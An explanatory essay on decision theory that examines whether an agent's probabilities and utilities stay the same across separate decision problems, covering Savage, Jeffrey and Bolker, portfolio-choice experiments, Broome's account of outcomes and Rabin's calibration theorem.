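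Once every event has a probability, every act with finitely many outcomes amounts to a lottery. If rain has a probability of 0.6, leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery with a 0.6 chance of getting wet and a 0.4 chance of being free. Savage could then use von Neumann and Morgenstern's result to obtain utilities. (For acts with infinitely many possible outcomes he added P7: if every outcome that *g* might yield in an event is at least as good as the whole act *f*, then *g* is at least as good as *f* given that event.)

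According to the complete theorem, if an agent's ranking satisfies the postulates, there is exactly one probability function, and one utility function apart from the choice of zero point and unit, such that the agent always ranks acts by expected utility. The probability is unique only if we also require that the value of an outcome not vary with the state. Much of the later debate about uniqueness is about this condition.

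### One ranking, many decision problems

In Savage's theory, a decision problem is a small set of acts drawn from the domain. The umbrella problem contains two of the nine acts in the walker's toy domain, and another problem might contain three others. The agent uses the same ranking for every problem and picks the highest-ranked act available. Since a single pair of probability and utility functions represents this ranking, the same probabilities and utilities apply in every problem whose acts belong to the domain.

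If the acts are split between two rankings, Savage's theorem can give the same agent two different probabilities for one event. Suppose one ranking covers every act that pays either $100 or nothing, and another covers every act that pays either $50 or nothing. The agent's preferences can satisfy P1 to P6 with a probability of rain of 0.6 in the first ranking and 0.4 in the second. P4 holds trivially in each, because there is no second prize to compare. The theorem then applies to each ranking separately, and each probability is unique within its ranking.

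If all the acts that pay $100, $50 or nothing are in a single ranking, P4 applies to the two pairs of bets together, and the agent must give up at least one of its preferences. The probability in Savage's theorem is therefore unique *for a given ranking*. The theorem assumes that there is one ranking, so it is no argument against having two. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017) lists four things with which Savage's system starts: states, outcomes, acts and a preference relation over the acts.

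One reason to rank acts from different problems together is that the problems can be combined into one. Savage proposed treating a whole plan as a single decision. Someone about to break a sixth, possibly rotten egg into an omelet should consider "break it into the bowl, and if that spoils the omelet, have toast" rather than only "break it into the bowl". Choices made at one time can be combined in the same way. The walker deciding about the umbrella and the washing can treat them as one problem with four acts. If the utilities of the two results add up, the expected utilities are as follows.

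| Combined act | Probability of rain 0.6 | Probability of rain 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella, hang washing indoors | 10 | 10 |
| Take the umbrella, hang washing in the garden | 9 | 13 |
| Leave the umbrella, hang washing indoors | 9 | 13 |
| Leave the umbrella, hang washing in the garden | 8 | 16 |

The walker with two credences took the umbrella and hung the washing in the garden. That combination is not best at either of those credences, or at any other except exactly 0.5, where all four acts tie at 10. Merging the two problems turns a demand for stability across problems into a demand for stability within one, which the expected-utility formula does impose.

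This gives the walker a good reason to use one credence, but only if the walker merges the problems. Savage took the idea to its limit, a single decision about how to act for the rest of one's life in every possible circumstance. He called this "utterly ridiculous" because no one could do it. People cannot even plan a picnic that way. In practice, he thought, they consider only small, simplified problems, and he knew of no general rule for selecting them. An agent who does this may never put the two bets on rain, or the umbrella and the washing, into the same problem. The single ranking is then an ideal against which the agent can check its choices, and the agent will notice a mismatch only if it checks.

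### What counts as an outcome

Even a single ranking may be consistent with the rain-and-coin pattern, because the postulates do not determine how finely outcomes are described. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.45 in rain and wants a taxi home, which costs $80, only if it rains. Winning nothing has utility 0. Winning $50 has utility 1 in any weather, since it won't cover the fare, while winning $100 has utility 3 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry.

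For a prize of $100, betting on rain has an expected utility of 0.45 × 3 = 1.35. Betting on heads, which pays half the time in either weather, has an expected utility of 0.5 × (0.45 × 3 + 0.55 × 2) = 1.225. For a prize of $50, the expected utilities are 0.45 for rain and 0.5 for heads. This person therefore bets on rain for the larger prize and on heads for the smaller one, with the same 0.45 credence in rain throughout.

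If the outcomes are "$100", "$50" and "nothing", these choices violate P4. Listing "$100 on a wet day" and "$100 on a dry day" as separate outcomes removes the violation, because the $100 bets then no longer offer the same prize on two events and P4 does not apply to them. A similar move may reconcile the choices of Allais's gamblers with the theory. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $500,000 could be much worse than merely winning nothing. If it has a utility of −10, while $500,000 has a utility of 1 and $2,500,000 a utility of 2, then the expected utility is 1 for bet I and 0.99 for bet II, and 0.11 for bet III and 0.2 for bet IV, so one utility function fits both choices.

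These redescriptions create a problem within Savage's theory. If "$100 on a wet day" is an outcome, the domain must contain an act that yields it in dry weather, which makes no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies this as a tension inside the theory. P2 and P3 are plausible only for detailed outcomes, but the more detail we add, the more impossible acts the agent has to rank. Later versions require fewer such acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reports that Gaifman and Liu obtained essentially Savage's result with only two constant acts. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, instead let the value of an outcome depend on the event in which it occurs, but then the probabilities are no longer unique.

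If redescription can turn any difference between two situations into a difference between outcomes, then every pattern of choice satisfies the axioms under some description, and the axioms no longer require an agent to be consistent in anything. So we have to decide which differences matter. The person who wants a taxi has a use for $100 in the rain that they don't have in dry weather. An agent who becomes more hopeful about the rain when the prize is larger values the money equally in either weather. The postulates don't distinguish these two agents by their bets alone, so we also need to know what the agents care about.

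### Jeffrey and Bolker: ranking propositions

Another restriction in Savage's theory led Jeffrey to a different starting point. P2 is reasonable only if the choice of act does not affect the probability of the states. A smoker who is thinking of quitting might define the states by how long they will live, but smoking makes a long life less likely. To apply Savage's theory, the smoker must find other states, such as the different ways their body may react to smoking. Choosing suitable states already requires some knowledge of the smoker's beliefs, although the theory was supposed to derive those beliefs from preferences.

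Jeffrey gave up the division into acts, states and outcomes. In his theory the agent ranks *propositions*, including acts, so "I leave the umbrella at home" belongs to the same ranking as "it rains this afternoon". The formula that *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses for the desirability of an act applies here to every proposition. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it might come true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. These ways need not be final outcomes, since we can divide them further and apply the formula again without changing the result.

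The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding representation theorem. It applies to a collection of propositions that includes their negations and combinations, and in which one can always divide a proposition into finer ones. The agent does not rank the impossible proposition. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and it must satisfy two further conditions. The first, *averaging*, requires that if two propositions exclude each other, the proposition that one or the other is true is neither better than both nor worse than both. If you prefer snow to rain, "snow or rain" falls between them.

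*Impartiality* is harder to grasp, but it does the same job as P4. Suppose rain and fog each have a desirability of 0 and sunshine has a desirability of 10. Their probabilities are 0.2 for rain, 0.3 for fog and 0.2 for sunshine. By the same formula, "rain or sunshine" has a desirability of 10 × 0.2/0.4 = 5, while "fog or sunshine" has a desirability of 10 × 0.2/0.5 = 4, because fog is more probable than rain. The agent would be indifferent between the two combinations only if rain and fog were equally probable. Impartiality says that if rain and fog pass this test of equal probability with sunshine, they must also pass it with any other proposition that excludes both and is better or worse than they are. Jeffrey wrote that the axiom "is there because we need it".

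If a ranking satisfies these conditions, some probability function and some desirability function together represent it. As in Savage's theory, the umbrella and washing problems are linked because their different propositions belong to one ranking. The agent doesn't have to rank impossible acts, because the ranking includes only propositions that the agent thinks could be true. A drawback is that several probability functions may represent the same ranking.

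Jeffrey's theory is also more permissive about the agent with the two bets. Imagine a superstitious gambler who thinks that a large bet on rain helps to bring it on. This gambler may have a credence in rain of 0.6 given a $100 bet on rain and 0.4 given a $50 bet on rain. Both credences come from one probability function, and the gambler can rationally bet on rain for $100 and on heads for $50. An agent who thinks the weather takes no notice of bets cannot use this defence. For that agent, the credence in rain given either bet is just the credence in rain, and if money is worth the same in all weathers, the two choices cannot both maximise expected desirability. (The philosopher Isaac Levi rejects probabilities for one's own acts as meaningless, but James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz defend them.)

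### Tomorrow's ranking

Savage's and Jeffrey's theorems each concern a single preference ranking and the functions that represent it. Neither has an axiom that compares an agent's ranking on Monday with its ranking on Tuesday. In Savage's words, the person "decides 'now' once for all". The plan chosen may cover many later occasions, such as having toast if the omelet is ruined, but the postulates apply to the choice of the plan. Someone who makes this plan, then finds the egg rotten and goes to a restaurant instead, has changed preferences since making it. The earlier and later preferences may each belong to a ranking that satisfies every postulate.

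P2 comes closest to a rule about learning. It lets us define an agent's preference between two acts given an event, because states outside the event don't matter when the acts agree there. These conditional preferences give us conditional probabilities. The probability of *B* given *D* is the probability that both occur divided by the probability of *D*, which Pawitan and Lee call the key formula for learning from experience. But a conditional probability held on Monday describes the agent's preferences on Monday, among acts whose outcomes differ only if *D* occurs. Adopting it as the new credence in *B* after learning *D* requires a further rule, conditionalization. For example, a walker may have a credence of 0.8 on Monday that it will rain given a falling barometer. On Tuesday she can see the barometer fall, learn nothing else, and lower her credence in rain to 0.3 without violating any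 of Savage's postulates on either day.

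## When separate decision problems share one utility function

Suppose an investor divides one sum of money between two assets when the chance of a drought is one half, and another sum when the chance is one quarter. She never has to choose between a portfolio in the first problem and a portfolio in the second. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom nevertheless requires that she can rank the two, because it applies to every pair of lotteries. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2016), in *What Are Asset Demand Tests of Expected Utility Really Testing?*, note that von Neumann and Morgenstern, and later Aumann, thought completeness over all lotteries was of "dubious validity". Kubler, Selden and Wei therefore ask which axioms would give the investor one utility function if she ranks only the portfolios she might actually have to choose between. Maximising expected utility within each problem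 does not guarantee that she has the same utility function in both.

### Portfolios at one set of probabilities

All the problems in their theory have the same form. Each has a fixed number of states with known probabilities, and for each state a security pays one token if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. The agent has a budget and buys a portfolio of these securities at given prices, which amounts to choosing how many tokens to receive in each state. I write (9, 1) for nine tokens in state 1 and one in state 2. I will call all the problems with the same probabilities a *family*, whatever their prices and budgets.

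The first setting has only one family. The agent's ranking of portfolios is complete, transitive and continuous, and it satisfies three further axioms. *Strict Monotonicity* requires the agent to prefer more tokens in one state if it gets no fewer in the others.

*Tradeoff Consistency* requires that if two increases in one state make up for the same loss in another, they are worth the same in every comparison within the family. Suppose the two states are equally likely, and the agent is indifferent between (1, 1) and (4, 0), and also between (9, 1) and (16, 0). Going from 1 token to 4 in state 1 makes up for losing the only token in state 2, and so does going from 9 to 16. The two increases are therefore worth the same to this agent, so if going from 1 to 4 also makes up for a fall from 4 to 1 in state 2, going from 9 to 16 must do so too.

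An agent who satisfies these two axioms maximises expected utility, but possibly with the wrong probabilities. For example, an agent who squares each stated probability before using it satisfies both axioms. If the stated probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this agent behaves as though they were about 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105.

The third axiom, *Local Risk Attitude Congruence*, excludes such cases. Near some sure amount, the agent must either like the sure amount at least as much as every small gamble with the same average, or like every such gamble at least as much as the sure amount. Suppose an agent has logarithmic utility and acts on probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 when the true chances are even. The portfolio (1, 1), which pays one token for sure, has an expected utility of 0, while (1.1, 0.9) has about 0.015 and (0.9, 1.1) about −0.025. Both gambles average one token, but the agent prefers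 the first to the sure token and the sure token to the second.

Kubler and colleagues prove that an agent satisfies all three axioms in a family exactly when the following formula represents its ranking:

$$U(c\mid\pi)=f\Big(\pi,\ \sum_{s}\pi_s\,v_\pi(c_s)\Big)$$

Here *c<sub>s</sub>* is the number of tokens in state *s*, *π<sub>s</sub>* is the probability of that state, and *v<sub>π</sub>* is the utility function for tokens. Because *f* increases with the sum, it doesn't affect which portfolio in the family is best. The theorem also requires *v<sub>π</sub>* to be concave or convex over some small range of amounts, a condition that no finite set of choices could refute. The subscript on *v<sub>π</sub>* matters most for our question, because it means the agent can have one utility function for tokens when the chances are even and a different one when they are not.

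### What it takes to share a utility function

The second setting has many families of portfolios, one for each set of probabilities. The agent ranks the portfolios within each family but never compares portfolios from different families. If it satisfies the three axioms in each family, it maximises expected utility in each, but the axioms alone do not require its utility functions for different families to be related.

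*Modified Tradeoff Consistency* extends Tradeoff Consistency from one family to another. When the two states were equally likely, the agent found the increase from 1 to 4 tokens equal to the increase from 9 to 16. These increases must also be equal when state 1 has a probability of 0.4. So if the agent is indifferent between (1, 1) and (4, 1/9) at that probability, it must also be indifferent between (9, 1) and (16, 1/9). An agent whose utility is the square root of the number of tokens meets this condition, since the first two options each have an expected utility of 1 and the last two each have an expected utility of 1.8.

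The proof relies on equal steps in utility like these. The indifferences at even chances show that *v*(4) − *v*(1) equals *v*(16) − *v*(9) in that family, and one can construct similar comparisons for other amounts. Under the new axiom, steps that are equal in one family are equal in every family. Two utility functions that agree on all equal steps can differ only in their zero point and unit, so they count as the same function and *v* no longer needs a subscript.

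In the third setting the agent can also compare portfolios from different families, so it ranks every combination of payoffs and probabilities. Even a shared utility function doesn't determine these comparisons, because *f* may still depend on the probabilities. Suppose an agent's expected utility is the average square root of its tokens, and *f* raises this to the power of *π*<sub>1</sub>, the probability of state 1. Sixteen tokens for certain are then worth 4<sup>0.5</sup> = 2 if state 1 has a probability of 0.5, but only 4<sup>0.25</sup>, or about 1.41, if it has a probability of 0.25, so the agent prefers the first case even though it gets sixteen tokens in both.

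*Certainty Uniqueness* rules this out by requiring that a sure amount be worth the same whatever the probabilities of the states. If we add this axiom to those of the second setting, *f* no longer depends on the probabilities, and the agent ranks all the prospects by the expectation of one utility function.

This is a weak requirement, and Kubler and colleagues think it would be very surprising if people systematically violated it. It can't replace Modified Tradeoff Consistency either. They give the example of an agent who values a portfolio at

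$$\Big(\sum_s \pi_s\,c_s^{\,\pi_1/2}\Big)^{1/\pi_1}$$

This agent values sixteen sure tokens at 4 in every family. But its utility function is the fourth root of the number of tokens when *π*<sub>1</sub> is 0.5 and the eighth root when *π*<sub>1</sub> is 0.25. The agent satisfies Certainty Uniqueness and maximises expected utility in each family without having a single utility function across families.

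Another way to get a shared utility function, if there are at least three states, is to assume that the agent is indifferent between any two prospects that give the same overall chances of the same amounts. A portfolio that pays 10 tokens in state 1 and nothing in states 2 and 3 is the same lottery whether states 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.3. The agent must therefore value it equally in both families, and enough comparisons of this kind guarantee that the two families share a utility function. Ordinary Tradeoff Consistency is then sufficient. But this assumes that the agent compares prospects across families, which the investor in our example never does.

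### A utility function that depends on the probabilities

An earlier paper by the same economists contains a simple case of an agent whose utilities change between families. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2014), in *Asset Demand Based Tests of Expected Utility Maximization*, consider three states and the utility function

$$v_\pi(c)=-\big(e^{-\pi_1 c}+e^{-\pi_2 c}+e^{-\pi_3 c}\big)$$

The utility of the tokens depends on the probabilities of the states. These probabilities are constant within any one family, so *v<sub>π</sub>* is an ordinary utility function there and always gives more tokens a higher value. Between families, *v<sub>π</sub>* changes by more than its zero point and unit.

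The utility of five tokens changes with the probabilities of the states. On a scale where 0 tokens have a utility of 0 and 10 tokens have a utility of 1, five tokens have a utility of about 0.84 when each state has a probability of 1/3, and about 0.78 when the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

Suppose this agent faces the second set of probabilities and can have either five tokens for certain or ten tokens if state 1 occurs and nothing otherwise. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.8, so the agent takes it. With the utilities it uses when the states are equally likely, it would have taken the five tokens, because their utility would be 0.84. But someone who observed the agent at only one set of probabilities could not distinguish it from a standard expected-utility maximiser.

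Independence excluded this kind of shift for the traveller choosing between Bangkok, Cardiff and Amsterdam, because every lottery belonged to one ranking. The rankings here are separate, and each satisfies the axioms on its own.

Kubler and colleagues suggest that someone's utilities might depend on the probabilities because the person becomes more averse to risk as the probabilities of two states move further apart. In their illustration, the utility of *c* tokens is *c* raised to a power that falls as the gap between the probabilities grows. If the power is 1 minus the gap, it equals 1 at even chances, and the agent would exchange 100 tokens in one state for 50 tokens for certain. If the probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4, the power is 1/2. A claim to 100 tokens in the less likely state is then worth only 6.25 tokens for certain, although it pays 25 on average.

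They reason that the agent does not know the prices in advance and may find that the security she most wants pays off only in an unlikely state, so before seeing the prices she would rather face even chances. That may be a good reason to prefer one family of problems to another, but it seems a poor reason to be more cautious within a family, since she knows the prices by the time she divides her budget.

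The example still shows that stable utilities are an additional assumption. Economists who study the value of information usually assume, without comment, that an investor's utility function stays the same when news changes the probabilities, so they attribute the whole change in her portfolio to the news.

### Experiments with budgets

Syngjoo Choi and colleagues developed a way to collect many portfolio choices from one person in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty* (2007). Each subject divided a budget between two securities by clicking on a point on a budget line on a computer screen, over 50 rounds with varying prices. Some subjects faced even chances throughout and others faced uneven ones. Kubler and colleagues observe that the estimated attitudes to loss and disappointment differed significantly between the two treatments. But each treatment had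 different subjects, so the results don't show that anyone's utilities changed with the probabilities.

To interpret the later experiments, we need a measure of how far someone's choices depart from a theory. Suppose two states are equally likely, and a token costs 1 credit in state 1 and 2 credits in state 2. A subject spends 60 credits on 10 tokens in state 1 and 25 in state 2. The reverse portfolio, with 25 tokens in state 1 and 10 in state 2, offers the same chances of the same amounts for 45 credits, leaving 15 credits to buy more tokens. The subject therefore chose a *stochastically dominated* portfolio, meaning that another affordable one gave at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a better chance of reaching some.

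This purchase alone fits some ranking of portfolios, perhaps that of a person who prefers tokens in state 2. But the subject might spend 60 credits on 25 tokens in state 1 and 10 in state 2 when the prices are reversed in the next round. In each round, the portfolio bought in the other round would have cost only 45 credits, so no ranking that always favours more tokens fits both choices.

Researchers usually measure inconsistency with a score that the economist Sydney Afriat proposed. They shrink every budget by the same proportion, only until such contradictions disappear, and the score is the fraction that remains. In this example it is 45/60, or 0.75. A score of 0.9 means roughly that the subject wasted up to a tenth of the budget through inconsistent choices. Researchers can calculate separate scores for how closely choices fit some ranking, a ranking that respects stochastic dominance,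 and expected utility maximisation.

Polisson, Rojo Arjona and colleagues (2018), in *Asset Demand Tests of Risk Preferences with Probability Dependent NM Indices*, used this method to look for changes within the same person. They gave 61 undergraduates at the University of Leicester 80 problems each, with two securities and random prices. The problems came in random order, 20 for each of four pairs of state probabilities: 1/8 and 7/8, 1/4 and 3/4, 3/8 and 5/8, and 1/2 and 1/2. At a threshold of 0.9, the choices of nearly 74 per cent of the subjects fitted a utility function that respects stochastic dominance. About 66 per cent of subjects made choices that fitted expected utility with a separate utility function for each pair of probabilities, but only about 34 per cent made choices that fitted it with a single utility function for all four pairs.

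So roughly a third of the subjects maximised expected utility, to this standard, within each family but not across all four. They behaved like the agent in the example, though a third may be an overestimate. Four utility functions can fit any choices that one can, and a test with 20 choices has less room for contradictions than a test with 80. Someone with stable utilities who made occasional mistakes could therefore pass the four smaller tests and fail the large one. Polisson and colleagues report that their basic results survive a correction for how permissive each model is.

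A different theory, *rank-dependent utility*, fitted about 52 per cent of the subjects. It keeps one utility function for tokens but replaces the probabilities with decision weights, which depend on how good an outcome is compared with the others. Some people whose utilities appear to change may therefore have stable utilities but treat probabilities unusually. Choices at only one pair of probabilities would not easily distinguish these explanations.

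*Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2021) is a larger study that tested expected utility within a single family of problems. In it, 168 students at Berkeley and UCLA each faced 50 problems with three securities and three equally likely states. The choices of 27 students were perfectly consistent with some ranking, but every student made some choices that violated stochastic dominance, so none maximised expected utility perfectly. For 85 per cent of the students, requiring a ranking that respects dominance reduced consistency more than the further requirement of expected utility did. For 65 students, the further requirement did not reduce consistency.

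Some subjects chose in very regular patterns. One bought nearly equal numbers of tokens in every state, as an extremely cautious person would. Another spent nearly everything on the cheapest security, as someone who cares only about the average payoff would. A third spent about the same amount on each security, as someone with logarithmic utility would when the states are equally likely.

The published version of *Ever since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) keeps the conclusion that, for the vast majority of subjects, departures from Independence are small compared with departures from the more basic axioms. That favours expected utility within one family of decision problems, but the probabilities never changed, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the subjects would have kept the same utilities at other probabilities.

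Experiments with only two securities can be an easy test of expected utility. Dembo and colleagues simulated subjects who chose at random but never violated stochastic dominance. More than 80 per cent of them scored above 0.9 for expected utility with two securities, compared with just over 20 per cent with three. The Leicester experiment had two securities, so some of the 66 per cent who passed within each family may have passed because the test was easy, which makes that figure weaker support for expected utility. But the easy test doesn't explain why so many of the same subjects failed when a single utility function had to fit all four pairs.

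The latest test drops the assumption that subjects know all the probabilities. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed the choices of 154 subjects from an earlier experiment with three securities. The subjects knew that state 2 had a probability of 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 was divided between states 1 and 3.

This allows a subject to behave like the agent with two credences in rain. Suppose a subject takes the most tokens in state 2 although a token in state 1 is cheaper. For someone with a single credence function, that makes sense only if state 1 has a probability below 1/3. The prices of states 1 and 3 then swap, and the subject again takes the most tokens in state 2, which makes sense only if state 3 has a probability below 1/3. The two probabilities add up to 2/3, so they cannot both be below 1/3. Yet both choices can fit one consistent ranking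 of portfolios, such as that of a person who dislikes relying on unknown probabilities.

The table gives the percentage of subjects in each experiment who scored above 0.9. The dominance column refers to a single set of probabilities over the states, and in the last row these probabilities are equal.

| Experiment | Subjects | Respects dominance | Expected utility with one utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
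| Polisson and colleagues, two states, four pairs of probabilities | 61 | 74 | 34 |
| Dembo and colleagues, two equally likely states | 956 | 65.0 | 63.4 |
| Dembo and colleagues, three equally likely states | 168 | 48.2 | 36.9 |
| Dembo and colleagues, three states, two of unknown probability | 154 | 44.8 | 28.6 |

In the last experiment, 68.2 per cent of subjects passed when the dominance test used only the probabilities they had been told. Requiring one probability function over all three states lowered this to 44.8 per cent, and allowing other probabilities for the two unknown states made little difference. So for a sizeable group, the single probability function failed to fit even before utilities were considered.

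The largest drop between the last two columns, 40 percentage points, is in the first row, where one utility function has to cover four pairs of probabilities. Requiring expected utility makes little difference when the probabilities never change, at least in the easy test with two states. The experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but I think the pattern makes it unlikely that people's utilities, as economists infer them from choices, are generally independent of the probabilities. The study with the most direct evidence is also the smallest, and Columbia Business School's entry for the paper lists no journal.

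### If the numbers may change freely

One could respond to these results by giving each decision problem its own utility function. The theory would then rule out very little, but it would still rule out some choices. Kubler and colleagues use the economist Hal Varian's work to derive a test for a single portfolio. If the probabilities are known, a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser would choose the portfolio only if it has fewer tokens for states where they cost more relative to the state's probability. The subject who bought 25 expensive tokens and 10 cheap ones at even chances fails this test, even if that round has its own utility function.

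If the credences may change as well, even this restriction disappears. An agent with logarithmic utility spends a share of its budget on each state equal to the state's probability. The subject spent 10 of the 60 credits on state 1 and 50 on state 2, as such an agent would with credences of 1/6 and 5/6. In the next round, with the prices reversed, the subject's purchases fit credences of 5/6 and 1/6. Each choice then maximises expected utility. Yet if both rounds pay out, the subject has spent 120 credits on 35 tokens in each state, and could have bought the same tokens for 90 by choosing, in each round, the portfolio chosen in the other.

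Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler studied a more general version of this problem in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (2002). They considered an agent who picks one option from every possible menu, and asked how many rankings are needed so that each choice is the best option on its menu according to at least one of them. They proved that *n* − 1 rankings are always enough for *n* options.

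If a restaurant has ten dishes, nine rankings can explain any pattern of choices a diner makes from the 1,013 possible menus with at least two dishes. The rankings are built around any dish that the diner would not choose from the full menu, such as the tuna. Each ranking puts a different one of the other nine dishes first and the tuna second. When the diner chooses one of those nine, the ranking with that dish first explains the choice. When the diner chooses the tuna, at least one other dish must be missing from the menu, and the ranking with the missing dish first explains the choice.

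We therefore learn nothing about this diner from an explanation with nine rankings, but we would learn a good deal from one with two, because the proportion of patterns that need fewer than *n* − 1 rankings approaches zero as the number of options grows. How we assign the rankings to the menus also matters. In the proof we look at what the diner chose and then pick a ranking to match, but Kubler, Selden and Wei's families depend on the probabilities, which an observer knows before the agent chooses. Choices can therefore contradict a theory with one utility function per family, and the choices of about a third of the Leicester students did.

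Other boundaries of this kind are possible. Kubler and colleagues cite John Conlisk's finding that violations of expected utility fell from about 50 per cent to about 32 per cent when the choices no longer included a sure thing. Someone might have one utility function for choices with a sure thing and another for choices without one, and experiments could refute this hypothesis.

### Menus and the description of outcomes

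A change of menu can give an agent a good reason to choose differently. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa describe a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon rather than steak. The waiter then says the restaurant also serves snails and frog's legs. The diner detests both, but changes the order to steak because a kitchen that offers such dishes can probably cook a steak properly. No single ranking of the dishes fits both choices. But the diner's utilities for good and bad steak stay the same, and only the credence that this steak will be good changes.

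Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) describes a guest who politely declines the last apple in a fruit basket but would have taken one if there had been two. The second apple changes what taking an apple amounts to, since the guest no longer deprives anyone else of the last one, but it gives the guest no information about the first apple. Sen concluded that we can't tell whether choices are consistent just by comparing them. We also have to know what the person is trying to do.

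We can give the guest a single utility function by listing "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" as separate outcomes. The same approach would work for the agent whose utilities depend on the probabilities. If "five tokens when the states are equally likely" and "five tokens when state 1 has a probability of 0.8" are separate outcomes, one utility function covers both families, assigning 0.84 to the first outcome and 0.78 to the second. As with the bets on rain, we need to limit such redescription, because otherwise no agent's utility function would ever count as having changed.

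Broome proposed a limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991), using the example of Maurice. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying would be cowardly when he could have gone climbing. These preferences form a circle. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the mountains, so there are four outcomes and his preferences among them don't form a circle.

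According to Broome, we should count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's defence succeeds if it is rational to mind being a coward, and the guest's succeeds if it is rational to care about manners. The person who needs a taxi in the rain has an even simpler defence. Allais's gamblers can appeal to disappointment only if it is rational to give it that much weight.

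By this standard, the Leicester students have a harder case to make. Five tokens are worth the same money whatever the probabilities were, and it is hard to see why anyone should care about those probabilities once they have the tokens. If it isn't rational to care, the outcomes are the same, and a student whose utilities vary with the probabilities has more than one utility function. Broome's principle alone doesn't show that this is irrational. We also need Modified Tradeoff Consistency, or some other reason to connect choices that the student never has to compare.

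People who think that reason can't criticise what anyone ultimately cares about will not accept this principle, because applying it requires first deciding which preferences are rational. They could ask instead what an agent in fact cares about. That would excuse Maurice if he sincerely minds cowardice, but not if he invents the distinction afterwards. His choices alone can't show which is the case, because nobody can offer him a choice between staying at home having turned down Rome and staying at home having turned down the mountains. What he has turned down depends on what else was on offer.

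## Whether the utility of money depends on current wealth

When outcomes are sums of money, economists usually describe each one by the agent's resulting total wealth. "Having $1,011" is a single outcome, whether the agent had $1,000 and won $11 or had $1,021 and lost $10. This practice relies on the *final-wealth assumption*, which holds that the agent ranks gambles over final wealth the same way whatever wealth it starts with. A single utility function then covers every bet the agent faces as its wealth changes. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that such an agent can't be consistently cautious about small sums without being absurdly cautious about large ones.

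### Rabin's calibration theorem

Suppose a risk-averse agent with wealth *w* turns down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11, as many people would. If the agent maximises expected utility, the bet must be worth less to it than keeping *w*, so

$$u(w+11)-u(w)<u(w)-u(w-10)$$

The eleven dollars above *w* add less utility than the ten dollars below it. On average, then, a dollar just above *w* is worth less than 10/11 as much as a dollar just below it. The agent is also risk-averse, which in expected utility theory means that each further dollar adds no more utility than the one before. The dollar at *w* + 11 is therefore worth no more than the average of the eleven, and the dollar at *w* − 10 is worth no less than the average of the ten. If *u*′ is marginal utility, the utility of one more dollar, then

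$$u'(w+11)\le\frac{u(w+11)-u(w)}{11}<\frac{10}{11}\cdot\frac{u(w)-u(w-10)}{10}\le\frac{10}{11}\,u'(w-10)$$

The two levels of wealth in this comparison are $21 apart. If the agent turns the bet down at every level of wealth in some range, marginal utility must fall to 10/11 of its value or less with every $21 increase in wealth in that range. Wakker (2005), in *Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin's calibration theorem*, calculates that after an increase of $2,100, marginal utility is at most (10/11)<sup>100</sup>, or 0.000073, of what it was.

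If the agent turns down the small bet at all levels of wealth, it must also turn down an even chance of losing $168 or winning any amount at all. Let the utility of one more dollar at the agent's present wealth be 1. The next $21 gained add at most 21 to utility, the $21 after that at most 21 × 10/11, and so on, so no gain of any size can add more than 21 × 11 = 231. The first $21 lost reduce utility by at least 21, the next $21 by at least 21 × 1.1, and so on. After eight such steps, a loss of $168, utility has fallen by at least 240, which is more than any gain can add.

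Rabin's own calculation lowers the loss that no gain can outweigh to $100, according to *Resolving Rabin's paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2020). A similar result holds over a limited range of wealth. *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist* (Rubinstein, 2006) gives a version in which the agent turns down the small bet at every level of wealth from nothing to $4,000. With $3,000, the agent must then turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $64,000. *Asset Integration and Attitudes to Risk* (Andersen, Cox and colleagues, 2017) cites one of Rabin's examples with higher stakes. Someone who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth between $100 and $300,000 will, when worth $290,000, turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million.

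Hardly anyone is that cautious, so at least one of the argument's premises must be false. Rabin and Richard Thaler rejected expected utility theory itself, calling it an "ex-hypothesis".

### Totals or changes

Rubinstein, in *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*, accepts the arithmetic but attributes the result to the assumption that utility depends on final wealth. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms constrain how an agent ranks lotteries over prizes, but they don't specify what a prize is. It could be a total, such as having $1,011, or a change, such as winning $11. An agent who ranks changes differently at each level of wealth can satisfy the axioms at every level, just as the investor with several families of portfolios could satisfy them within each family. Rabin's derivation then fails, because the inequalities at $1,000 and $1,021 belong to different utility functions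 and cannot be combined.

Rubinstein thinks it plausible that someone with $1,000 would turn down the small bet, an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11, but that the same person, starting from nothing, would prefer an even chance of $990 or $1,011 to a certain $1,000. The possible totals are the same in both cases. The person might turn down the bet out of an instinctive dislike of risk, but when starting from nothing might find the three sums so alike that they simply compare averages, and the gamble's average is 50 cents higher.

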